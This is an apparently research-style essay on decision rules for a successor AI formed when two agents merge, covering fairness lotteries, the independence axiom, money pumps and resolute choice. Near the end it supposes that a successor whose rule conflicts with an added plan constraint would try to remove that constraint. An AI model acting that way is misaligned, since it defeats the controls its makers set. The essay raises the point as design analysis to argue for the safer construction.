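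Epstein and Segal proved that, with a continuity condition, society must then rank lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple member of this family is

W = UA + UB + c·UA·UB

with c above 0. The award to A scores 1 and the fair coin scores 1 + c/4.

A quadratic function satisfies mixture symmetry. In a lottery between two tied options, each party's expected utility changes at a constant rate as the probability of one option rises from 0 to 1, so the score traces a parabola. The two ends are level because the options are tied, so the parabola is symmetric about its midpoint, and reversing the odds leaves the score unchanged. Randomization preference makes the parabola peak in the middle.

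The formula turns out to be a product rule in disguise, since

UA + UB + c·UA·UB = c·(UA + 1/c)·(UB + 1/c) − 1/c

It ranks options exactly as the product rule would if both zero points were lower by 1/c. It is close to the plain product when c is very large and close to the sum when c is very small, so a designer can choose c according to how much efficiency to give up for fairness.

This also answers the question that Diamond's example left open. If the prize is worth k to A and 1 to B, and c is 0.5, the fair toss beats giving the prize to A as long as k is below 4/3. But the best lottery is not always a fair one. It gives A about a 51% chance at k = 1.01 and a 75% chance at k = 4/3, and B loses its chance altogether only when k reaches 2. This answer depends on setting c to 0.5, and Epstein and Segal's axioms give no reason to choose that value.

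The value of c also depends on the units. If both scales are doubled, the term with c counts for twice as much relative to the sum. Epstein and Segal give another version that avoids this:

W = λ(UA² + UB²) + 2·UA·UB

Here λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this ranks options as the product does, and as λ approaches 1 the score approaches the square of the sum. The award scores λ and the coin scores (1 + λ)/2, which is higher for every λ below 1. Doubling both scales multiplies every score by four and leaves the ranking unchanged, but doubling only A's scale can change it, so the parties still have to agree how A's units compare with B's. With the product rule they need to agree only on the zero points.

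### Transforming each expectation

Harsanyi had a second argument for adding utilities, in which an impartial observer imagines that she is equally likely to turn out to be any member of society and asks what she would then want. As an expected utility maximizer, she treats the imagined chance of being A or B like any other chance, and so she averages their utilities. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, describe a version that keeps the two sorts of chance apart. The observer satisfies a form of independence for lotteries over who she will be, as long as the lottery over outcomes stays the same. With a further condition on the variety of preferences, she then ranks options by

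V = ½·φA(UA) + ½·φB(UB)

where φA and φB are increasing functions that transform each person's expected utility.

If both functions are square roots, the award to A scores ½·√1 + ½·√0 = 0.5 and the fair coin scores √0.5, about 0.71. The observer's overall chance of getting the prize is 0.5 either way. Under the award to A, her only uncertainty is whether she will be the certain winner or the certain loser. She prefers the coin because it gives each person an even chance of winning, whoever she turns out to be. Her preference satisfies Diamond's demand for ex ante fairness within Harsanyi's own setting.

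The family includes the earlier extremes. If φ leaves the utilities unchanged, V is the equal-weight sum, and if φ is a logarithm, V ranks options as the product rule does. The functions can also differ between people, which lets the observer account for their different attitudes to risk.

The square-root rule violates mixture symmetry. It scores (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) equally, at 0.5. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of the first and a 1/3 chance of the second scores about 0.58, while the lottery with those chances swapped scores about 0.56. Epstein and Segal would call this a bias towards A. A defender could answer that the first option produces more in total, so the two options are not mirror images. The choice between the families depends on how much one trusts mixture symmetry in cases less symmetrical than Diamond's.

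### Judging the results first

Every rule so far gives the same score to a fair coin and to a compromise worth exactly 0.5 to each party. Grant and colleagues report an objection from the economist Marc Fleurbaey that someone who cares about inequality should prefer the compromise, because it leaves the parties equal and the coin never does.

Fleurbaey's own rule, in *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006), reverses the order of the steps. It first scores each final distribution by its equal-equivalent, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages these scores over the possible results. If we compare distributions by averaging the square roots of the utilities, (1, 0) is as good as 0.25 each, because ½·√1 + ½·√0 = √0.25. The award therefore scores 0.25, and so does the coin, because both its results score 0.25.

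Fleurbaey defends this with an example. Suppose a device with Ann's name written on it will give her a prize. An impartial judge would think it no better or worse if the name were Bob's, so the judge should not care if the name is unreadable. A coin toss is like the device with the unreadable name, because the way the coin starts determines how it lands, and using a truly random device instead makes no practical difference. Either way, one person will win and the other will lose. An omniscient judge would know the winner and be indifferent between awarding the prize directly and tossing the coin, and Fleurbaey holds that other judges should copy the omniscient one whenever they can.

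He allows that people would prefer a coin toss if Ann had won the prize for being the niece of the king's butler. But if an earlier toss had chosen her, he finds it quite plausible that giving her the prize is as good as tossing again.

The argument shows that knowing the result gives a judge no reason to favour the toss. But Diamond claimed that B is owed a chance, not that the toss improves the result. An omniscient judge can know who will win and still think the loser should have had a chance. Fleurbaey's principle assumes that only final distributions count, which is the point in dispute. His story is stronger as an explanation of what people fear in an award, which is that someone picked the winner for a bad reason.

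The next table applies the rules to four options. Only comparisons along a row mean anything.

| Rule | Award to A | Fair coin | Coin that gives both a prize or neither | 0.5 each for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic, c = 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Transformed, square root | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ex post, square root | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

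Fleurbaey's rule satisfies independence but can't also satisfy the Pareto condition, and he accepts that his argument casts doubt on that condition. Suppose the compromise is worth only 0.4 to each party. A and B both prefer the fair coin, from which they expect 0.5. The ex post successor scores the compromise at 0.4 and the coin at 0.25, so it imposes the compromise on both. The product, quadratic and transformed rules never do this, because their scores rise whenever both parties' expected utilities rise. That gives two parties deciding whether to sign a strong reason to prefer these rules.

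### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant's case against independence doesn't depend on a coin flip. A married couple, again called Alice and Bob, must decide where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is strong enough that they would move to Boston if these were the only options. Bob also has an 80% chance of being offered a job in California, where he could do very important work. California is much better for him than either city, and for Alice it is about as good as Boston. They will go if he gets the offer. Otherwise, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the 80% of cases where he gets it.

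Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

With two cities, the product is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for Atlanta and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for Boston, so they choose Boston. When California is possible, they have to compare whole plans. If Atlanta is the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 and Bob expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, for a product of 0.370. If Boston is the fallback, they expect 0.40 and 0.88, for a product of 0.352, so they now choose Atlanta as the fallback.

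The choice reverses because the product depends on proportional changes. With only two cities, moving from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's utility by half but cuts Bob's in half. When the California job is also possible, the same switch raises Alice's expected utility by 10% and lowers Bob's by less than 5%. If they can also toss a weighted coin between the fallbacks, the chance that Atlanta is the fallback rises smoothly with the chance of the job. It is about 17% when the job's chance is 10%, 50% when it is 25%, and 100% once it reaches 40%.

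A fixed weighted sum can't produce this pattern, because California adds the same amount to both plans and so drops out of the comparison. With these numbers, the couple prefers Atlanta if Alice's weight is above 0.5 and Boston if it is below, regardless of the chance of a job.

| Rule | Atlanta | Boston | Atlanta as fallback | Boston as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6 on Alice | **0.440** | 0.400 | **0.600** | 0.592 |
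| Product | 0.120 | **0.160** | **0.370** | 0.352 |
| Quadratic, c = 1 | 0.920 | **0.960** | **1.650** | 1.632 |
| Transformed, square root | 0.611 | **0.632** | **0.790** | 0.785 |
| Ex post, square root | 0.373 | **0.400** | 0.608 | **0.613** |

The ex post rule keeps Boston as the fallback because it evaluates the couple's outcome in each case separately, and Bob gets no benefit from California if the offer never came. One reader of Garrabrant's example similarly suggested giving more to whichever partner has had worse luck.

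Another reader objected to treating the reversal as rational. This reader thought that Bob should insure Alice, so that if the offer fails they move to Boston and he compensates her, which would leave both better off than a random choice of city. Garrabrant agreed that if utility could pass freely between them, they should maximize the sum of their utilities and pay compensation. He had chosen a large decision so that no payment would obviously be enough. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* makes the same point against careless use of the product rule. When Alice and Bob bargain over tokens that are worth more to Bob, the rule can divide the tokens between them, even though both could do better if Bob took all the tokens and Alice got a fair share of the money. This happens because the rule was applied to a list of options that left out the best ones.

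The second objection was that groups have decision procedures, not preferences, so the couple's choices have no bearing on rationality. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. Designers don't need to settle this, because the successor is a single agent and will have whatever preferences they build into it. They do need to know whether it will stick to Atlanta after the offer fails, or whether a trader could profit by selling it a change of plan.

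### Recording the job offer

Another reader argued that the couple doesn't violate independence, because the outcomes should include whether the offer came. "Atlanta, with an offer" and "Atlanta, without one" are then different outcomes with their own utilities, so a single utility function can favour Bob in worlds with an offer and Alice in worlds without one. The reader thought this was more natural than letting preferences change with probabilities, since agents care about events in the world.

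Recording whether the offer came isn't quite enough. There is no offer either in the choice between two cities or after the job falls through, yet the couple prefers Boston in the first case and Atlanta in the second. In the second case Bob previously had a chance, so the outcome has to record how large that chance was. Broome and others give this answer to Diamond, and it has the same difficulty, since some combinations of outcome and history are impossible.

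The reader's proposal works better as advice about when to choose the utility function. If Alice and Bob choose it after they know the job's chance is 80%, they don't need to make it depend on the offer, because any fixed weight on Alice between 0.5 and 0.8 makes the successor take California if it can and Atlanta otherwise.

They could also let the scales depend on the options. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives a rule that sets each person's worst available option to 0 and best to 1, and adds the results. If the only options are Atlanta and Boston, they tie at 1. If the options are the possible plans covering both the job and the two cities, California with Atlanta as the fallback scores 1.14 and California with Boston as the fallback scores 1, so the couple again has a reason to prefer Atlanta. For any fixed list of options, the rule satisfies independence, so it still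 gives no advantage to a coin toss over a single prize.

### Bargaining once over whole policies

Parties who want a fair outcome but not a successor that violates independence can apply the product rule themselves. They list every policy the successor could follow, choose the one with the largest product of gains, and build an ordinary maximizer that will carry it out. The chosen policy is on the Pareto frontier, so some fixed weights make it optimal. For the couple, a weight of 0.65 on Alice's utility would work.

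In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Abram Demski applies this idea to an AI that doesn't know what its makers want. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its policy for all situations in advance and doesn't revise it when it learns more. In Demski's example, the AI considers two equally likely hypotheses, that humans value rainbows and that they value puppies. It will learn which is true within seconds of starting up. Filling one world with rainbows is worth 100 on the first hypothesis, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 on the second. Each hypothesis assigns value to what happens in both worlds, the one where it is true and the one where it is false.

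| Policy | Value if humans want rainbows | Value if humans want puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans turn out to want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The AI always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans want puppies. If we treat the hypotheses as parties, this is a corner solution on a flat frontier, and the puppy hypothesis gets nothing because puppies are slightly harder to produce.

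Demski proposes that the hypotheses bargain once, before the AI learns anything. The disagreement point is what an AI that does update would do, so each hypothesis does at least as well as it would under that default. The AI then follows the policy with the largest product of gains over the default. Because that policy is Pareto-optimal, one can describe the AI as maximizing expected utility with different starting probabilities, which Demski calls a fair prior. He contrasts this with Garrabrant's proposal, which breaks the axioms of expected utility theory.

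The fair prior has the same weakness as any fixed weight on a flat frontier. In the example, the default is on the frontier, because any gain for rainbows reduces puppies in the same proportion. The prior that supports the default gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, about 47%. At that prior all three policies score about 94.7, so the AI would be indifferent between following the agreed policy and making only rainbows. It would need an instruction to follow the agreed policy, just as A and B need to toss their coin before they build a successor.

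Demski points out another problem, which arises when two of the hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of gains can't rise above zero without making someone worse off. The AI is then indifferent between the default and a policy that would help a third hypothesis without hurting the other two. Two parties facing war don't have this problem, since both gain from avoiding it, but a merger of many parties might.

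Bargaining once also brings back Ngo's worry. A weight of 0.65 on Alice suits an 80% chance of California. If the job disappears before the couple applies and they keep this weight, they will move to Atlanta, although the product rule would now choose Boston. The parties can avoid this only by listing such cases when they bargain, and Ngo doubted that anyone could list them all.

### A planner whose choices are random

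The other way to avoid a successor that values fairness is to average the parties' choices instead of their utilities. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, start from agents whose choices are partly random and describe each agent by how often it picks each option. Their Pareto condition requires the planner to satisfy any linear comparison of these frequencies that holds for every agent. For example, if every agent picks x more often than y, or at least twice as often, the planner must too. They prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when its choice frequencies are a weighted average of the agents' frequencies, with the same weights for every decision.

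In their example, two equally large groups choose between *a* and *b*. In the first group 90% prefer *a*, and in the second 30% do. With equal weights, the planner picks *a* 60% of the time. A planner that adds utilities, scoring each person 1 if they prefer *a* and −1 if they prefer *b*, always picks *a*, because the group averages of 0.8 and −0.4 have a positive sum. This breaks the condition, since at least a tenth of each group chooses *b* and the planner never does.

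Adding utilities also makes the answer depend on their scale. If everyone in the second group feels three times as strongly, its average becomes −1.2 and the planner always picks b. The planner that averages choices still picks a 60% of the time.

The theorem excludes A and B because it assumes that agents are never exactly indifferent, and an agent with one fixed utility function is indifferent between some options. But the rule is still easy to apply to them. A always chooses paperclips and B always chooses staples, so a planner with equal weights chooses each half the time, which is the random ballot again. The planner doesn't prefer the toss to its prizes, and no one has to compare A's utilities with B's.

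Its Pareto condition is weaker than it sounds, because it covers how often agents choose something, not how much they expect to gain. If A and B each have utility equal to the square root of the metal they get, each would always choose to take all of it, so the planner never divides it. Yet both would prefer an even split to a coin flip for all of it.

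## Checking that such a successor keeps to its plan

A successor that prefers a coin toss to either prize still has to hand over the prize once the coin has landed, and by then one party has no chance left. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) gives the standard example of the trouble this can cause. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The coin lands for Abigail. If the mother now considers the choice afresh, she again prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she tosses again. The same thing happens whoever wins, and neither child ever gets the treat.

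Machina answers that Benjamin has already had his chance. On this view, a risk that someone has run and lost is used up, but it still mattered.

The answer works only if the mother judges what she does on heads partly by what she would have done on tails. Giving Abigail the treat on heads is fair only because Benjamin would have received it on tails. A successor can reason the same way by scoring its options from the moment before the toss. The next table applies the product rule to a prize worth 1, after A has won the first toss.

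| Option after A wins | A and B, judged afresh | Product | A and B, counted from before the toss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give A the prize | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Toss again | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Give B the prize | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

If A wins the first toss, a successor that judges the situation afresh will find another toss best. Counted from before the first toss, though, tossing again whenever A wins would give B a three-quarters chance of the prize, so giving it to A is best. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, use the same figures to explain why the mother should stop after one toss, since a second would give Benjamin three times Abigail's chance. They accept that there may be another reason to stop, which is that the treat belongs to the winner once the coin has landed.

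These figures assume that the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins. If she tossed again whoever won, the chances would stay even, and the objection would be that the extra tosses waste the prize. Suppose each new toss uses up a tenth of what is left of the prize. A successor that applies the product rule afresh scores handing over the prize at 0 and another toss at 0.45 × 0.45, about 0.20, so it tosses again. After seven extra tosses less than half the prize remains, and the successor still prefers another toss. A successor that adds up the square roots of the parties' expected utilities is a little more careful, but it would still toss again whenever the toss used up less than half of what remained.

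### Foreseeing the change of mind

*On The Independence Axiom* (Ihor, 2026), a LessWrong post that defends giving up the axiom, describes a general result that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent that is both dynamically consistent and consequentialist must choose as if it satisfied independence. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later stage, it still wants to carry out the plan it chose at the start. It is consequentialist, in a technical sense unrelated to ethics, if its choice at each stage depends only on what can still happen. The mother who keeps tossing is consequentialist but abandons her plans, while Machina's mother keeps to her plan and is not consequentialist.

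A successor could try to keep both properties by predicting its own later choices and planning around them, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. Bradley and Stefánsson use a case with three people to show how this affects fairness. The decider can give a good to Rose, or toss a coin between Bill and Gwen, which wastes a little of the good. Suppose the waste is a tenth and the decider adds up the square roots of people's expected shares. Giving the good to Rose scores 1. The toss gives Bill and Gwen expected shares of 0.45 each and scores about 1.34, so the decider prefers it. But once the coin lands for Bill, giving him his 0.9 scores about 0.95, while giving the whole good to Rose still scores 1. A decider who judges afresh will ignore the toss and give the good to Rose.

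A sophisticated decider foresees this and gives the good to Rose at once. It wastes nothing, and to an outsider it looks like an ordinary expected utility maximizer. But it never holds the lottery, even though it thinks the lottery is better than every alternative. In a merger, B could expect no benefit from such a successor's preference for fair chances.

Bradley and Stefánsson think this conclusion is too pessimistic, since people regularly honour coin tosses. They argue that a chance is a benefit in itself, which Bill and Gwen keep however the coin lands, and that a decider who goes back on the result destroys that benefit. A decider who cares about the benefit will therefore want to honour the toss after seeing the result, without having to force herself. This argument works for people who value having had a chance, but A and B value a chance only for the paperclips or staples it may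 bring, so their successor needs some other reason to honour the result.

The same preference for fair chances can make an agent avoid information. If the decider already knows how a coin has landed, she can't use that coin to give two people an equal chance, so she would prefer to assign the sides before she learns the result. Bradley and Stefánsson regard this as a natural consequence of caring about chances, not evidence of irrationality. In practice it is a small problem, because a successor that has seen one coin land can usually toss another.

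### A penny for Boston

Critics of agents that violate independence usually test them with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time, ending up with what it had at the start minus some money. Garrabrant's couple are an obvious target because they would choose Boston over Atlanta if these were the only options, but prefer Atlanta as the fallback while Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California.

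Suppose the couple's current plan has Boston as the fallback. A trader charges them a penny to change it to Atlanta. The job offer then falls through, and the trader offers to switch them back to Boston for another penny. If they judge the two cities afresh, they accept, and they have paid two pennies to end up with their original plan.

Garrabrant replied that they would turn down the second trade. Bob stood to gain so much from the job that he can accept a worse city without it, even after the offer fails. Garrabrant applied the same reasoning to couples who never made a plan. Suppose Bob gets the offer, they decide to go, and the job's funding disappears overnight. They can still ask which fallback they would have chosen if they had thought about it beforehand, and move there.

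One reader was unsure what it means to say that the couple prefer Boston to Atlanta if they refuse to pay a penny for it. The answer in the discussion was that they prefer Boston when California was never possible, because Atlanta alone is too bad a deal for Bob. Their preference depends on that history, so a trader who wants to exploit it has to find them in that situation. This seems a sufficient answer to the money pump, although it means that nobody can tell which city the couple prefer without knowing what was possible earlier.

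Another reader thought the couple were just keeping an ordinary promise. Bob still wants Boston, but he now has to choose between Boston with an upset Alice and Atlanta with a contented one. This may well be true of most marriages, but it can't fully explain a successor's behaviour. A successor has no spouse to upset, so it would have to treat the promise itself as a reason to keep to the plan.

A third objection was that an agent can randomize its own actions only by refusing to update on what it knows, which violates Bayes' theorem. This objection confuses beliefs with values. The couple know that the job is gone and would bet accordingly, but unlike an expected utility maximizer, they still give weight to what Bob stood to gain.

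The reader who suggested that Bob should insure Alice thought that sticking to Atlanta was as bad as being pumped, because it meant refusing an arrangement that both would prefer. Whether such an arrangement exists depends on how much a payment is worth to each of them. With the utilities used for the couple earlier, Alice gains 0.2 from living in Atlanta and Bob gains 0.2 from living in Boston. If a payment is worth as much to Alice as it costs Bob, Boston with a payment can at best match Atlanta for both of them. Boston with a payment is better for both only if the money is worth more to her than to him, and then they should include that option among their plans from the start. The insurance also depends on Bob keeping a promise, because once the offer has failed, a couple who judge afresh will choose Boston anyway, and he no longer has any reason to pay.

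### Two refusals that leave both parties worse off

A money pump requires an outsider with something to sell, but the philosopher Johan Gustafsson found a case in which a fairness-minded decider harms everyone without one. He was criticizing ex ante prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people with worse prospects. The square-root rule and the product rule are examples of this view.

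Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, describes the case in general terms, and the following numbers fit it. A and B each have goods worth 1. A fair coin decides which of two transfers becomes possible:

- on heads, the successor can take 0.5 from B and use it to give A 0.6;
- on tails, it can take 0.5 from A and use it to give B 0.6.

After heads, the successor can leave A and B with 1 each or make a transfer that leaves A with 1.6 and B with 0.5. The square roots add up to 2 without the transfer and 1.97 with it, so the successor refuses. After tails, it refuses for the same reason. The next table compares its four possible plans before the toss.

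| Plan | A expects | B expects | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never transfer | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Transfer on heads only | 1.30 | 0.75 | 2.01 |
| Transfer on tails only | 0.75 | 1.30 | 2.01 |
| Always transfer | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

A and B both want the successor to make whichever transfer the toss selects, and by the successor's own rule that is the best plan. But if it applies the rule afresh after each toss, it never makes a transfer. The product rule gives the same result. Before the toss, the plan to transfer scores 1.10 against 1 for not transferring, but after either outcome, transferring scores only 0.8 against 1. The quadratic rule with c = 1 also gives this result. Gustafsson proves that such a case exists for every ex ante prioritarian rule.

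Foresight doesn't help the successor, because it has no decision to adjust before the toss, and after the toss it chooses between two certain results. One could object that "always transfer" was never available, because the successor knows it won't go through with it. Gustafsson answers that the only obstacle is the rule under test, so this obstacle can't excuse the rule's results.

This is awkward for a designer who preferred ex ante rules to ex post ones because they never overrule both parties. Gustafsson shows that ex ante rules have this advantage in a single choice but lose it over a series of choices. A successor that maximizes an equal-weight sum makes both transfers without planning, since 2.1 is more than 2.

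The remedy, which decision theorists call resolute choice, is to pick the best plan at the start and carry it out without reconsidering. A resolute successor would always transfer. It would also give Abigail the treat and refuse the trader's second offer.

### The date from which chances count

A resolute successor needs to know which moment counts as the start. Gustafsson objects that any choice of moment looks arbitrary. The first point in a diagram of the decision depends only on how far back the person drawing it chose to go.

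He shows that letting each agent count chances from the first choice it ever faces fails when several agents are involved. Suppose A and B had built one successor to act on heads and another to act on tails, each counting chances from when it is switched on. Both successors would refuse the transfer, and A and B would again expect 1 each when they could have had 1.05. Having everyone count from the beginning of time would avoid the clash, but people who might never have been born had no definite expectations then, and neither did two AIs that might never have been written.

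The date from which the successor counts chances can decide who gets the prize. Suppose a fair coin settled which of two AIs its makers would start first, and A won. The AIs later merge, and their successor has one indivisible prize to award. If the successor counts from the signing of the merger, giving the prize to A leaves B with no chance, so it tosses a coin. If it counts from before the makers' toss, the rule "the prize goes to whichever AI started first" gave each an even chance, so giving the prize to A is as fair as a new toss. The successor will then skip the toss if it takes any time or resources. The mother could refuse to keep tossing by replying that the loser had already had a chance, but here the same reply would deny B any toss after the merger.

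Harsanyi's biological lottery raises the same problem for people, because if we count the chances people had before birth, we can regard almost any inequality as the result of a lottery that everyone entered. Epstein and Segal's test is whether society really adopted the rule. For the two AIs, this means asking whether anybody had agreed, before the makers tossed their coin, that the winner would also get the prize. If nobody had, B can fairly say that the toss it lost was not a lottery for the prize.

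A merger has a better starting point than society does, because the parties sign a contract. Before signing, neither had agreed to be bound by anything, and afterwards neither controls the resources. The signing date is therefore a natural start, and the parties can write it into the successor. It also fits B's reason for joining, since B compared its chances under the merger with war on that day.

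Even with a contract, if the successor builds a replacement that counts chances from its own first day, the replacement may reopen draws that the successor had settled. The successor therefore has to pass on the original date. A later merger with a third agent raises the same problem. If the three parties start counting from the new contract, B's earlier loss no longer counts as a chance it has had, and B would gain from any new merger that brought another toss. The new contract therefore has to state that the old results still stand.

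### Whether keeping to the plan is rational

Ihor argues that people have misread Hammond's result, which shows that independence follows from dynamic consistency and consequentialism together. Someone who keeps to their plans but drops consequentialism can therefore violate independence and still be safe from money pumps. He compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before finding that geometry can be consistent without it.

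The logical point is correct, and one of his sharpest critics accepted it. The dispute is over whether it is reasonable to drop consequentialism. Gustafsson (2022), who defends each axiom of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments, also argues against resolute choice. The philosopher Elliott Thornley summarized the argument in the comments on Ihor's post. When a resolute agent has to carry out an unwelcome part of its plan, it can act against its preferences at that moment, which seems irrational, or change its preferences to suit the plan. If it changes them, the plan's success cannot be used to defend the preferences it had before.

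Ihor replied that an agent may have one unchanging preference about the whole course of events, which never conflicts with the plan. This is more convincing for a successor than for a person, because A and B decide what the successor prefers, while people do feel drawn to the other option. A and B don't need to defend the preferences of a successor that judges afresh, because they never wanted to build one.

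Thornley's dilemma still matters for how the two agents build the successor. If they give it a rule that judges each situation afresh and add a constraint that makes it follow the plan, it will prefer to remove the constraint whenever the rule and the constraint conflict, and a capable agent might find a way to do so. If they instead define its preferences over whole plans, counted from the signing, it will have no such preference. The second design is safer, though both behave identically as long as the constraint holds.

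Another critic thought it strange to guard against money pumps while dropping consequentialism. Money pumps are bad, on this view, because the agent ends up worse off by its own preferences, and an agent that sticks to a plan may likewise pass up an option it now prefers. Gustafsson's transfers count against this objection. In them, the successor that leaves both parties worse off than they could have been is the one that always does what now seems best, and this loss can be foreseen before the toss.

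One commenter added an argument based on the story of a hitchhiker stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue him only if he is going to pay on reaching town. Someone who considers only what can still happen will not pay once he is safe, so a driver who can predict this leaves him behind. Given the choice in advance, such a person would turn himself into someone who keeps commitments. B is in the driver's position when it signs. It hands over its resources only if it expects the successor to honour a toss that B wins, so it would give nothing to a successor that it expected to reconsider.

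The positive examples in *On The Independence Axiom* are less persuasive. The main one is an investor who maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth and bets differently depending on whether gains add up or compound. A critic pointed out that someone who simply values the logarithm of final wealth would behave in much the same way while satisfying independence. Ihor answered that the two behave differently when gains add up, because only his investor then ignores risk, and the critic replied that ignoring risk in large bets risks ruin. The critic seems to have the stronger argument, since nobody produced a case in which the investor keeps to a plan that he would reject if he evaluated it afresh. The case for dropping independence in a merger doesn't depend on this example, though, because it rests on the idea that B should have a chance.

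*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent's attitude to risky prospects is part of what it ultimately wants, its behavior over a series of choices can't show it to be irrational. A successor built to value fair chances is such an agent. Neither of the merging agents ultimately values fair chances, so they may still ask whether they want a successor that does.

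### What binding removes and what remains

A successor bound to the best plan from the date of signing avoids the endless coin tossing, the loss of pennies to the trader and the two refusals. It also regains the advantage lost in Gustafsson's case. If A and B both wanted it to depart from the plan at some stage, a plan that included that departure would have given both of them higher expectations at the start and ranked higher under every ex ante rule discussed here. So the successor never has to refuse both of its makers at once, provided the plan covers the situation.

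The successor must refuse them one at a time. When the offer fails, it must send Bob to Atlanta against his wishes, and after heads it must take 0.5 from B. The losing party has the same reason to renege as the loser of any coin toss, so that party must already have handed over its resources. Binding the successor to its plan also doesn't make the results equal, and a successor that looks only at expectations can't value equality.

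The hardest problem is handling situations that the plan left out. Garrabrant advises doing what one would have agreed to beforehand, but that depends on how likely things seemed at the time. For the couple, the likelier the job was, the stronger the case for Atlanta. If they never wrote the odds down, Alice gains by remembering the job as likely and Bob by remembering it as unlikely. A successor that discovers an unexpected ore deposit faces the same problem with A and B, because it has to estimate how probable the discovery was when the plan was made, though nobody had thought of it then.
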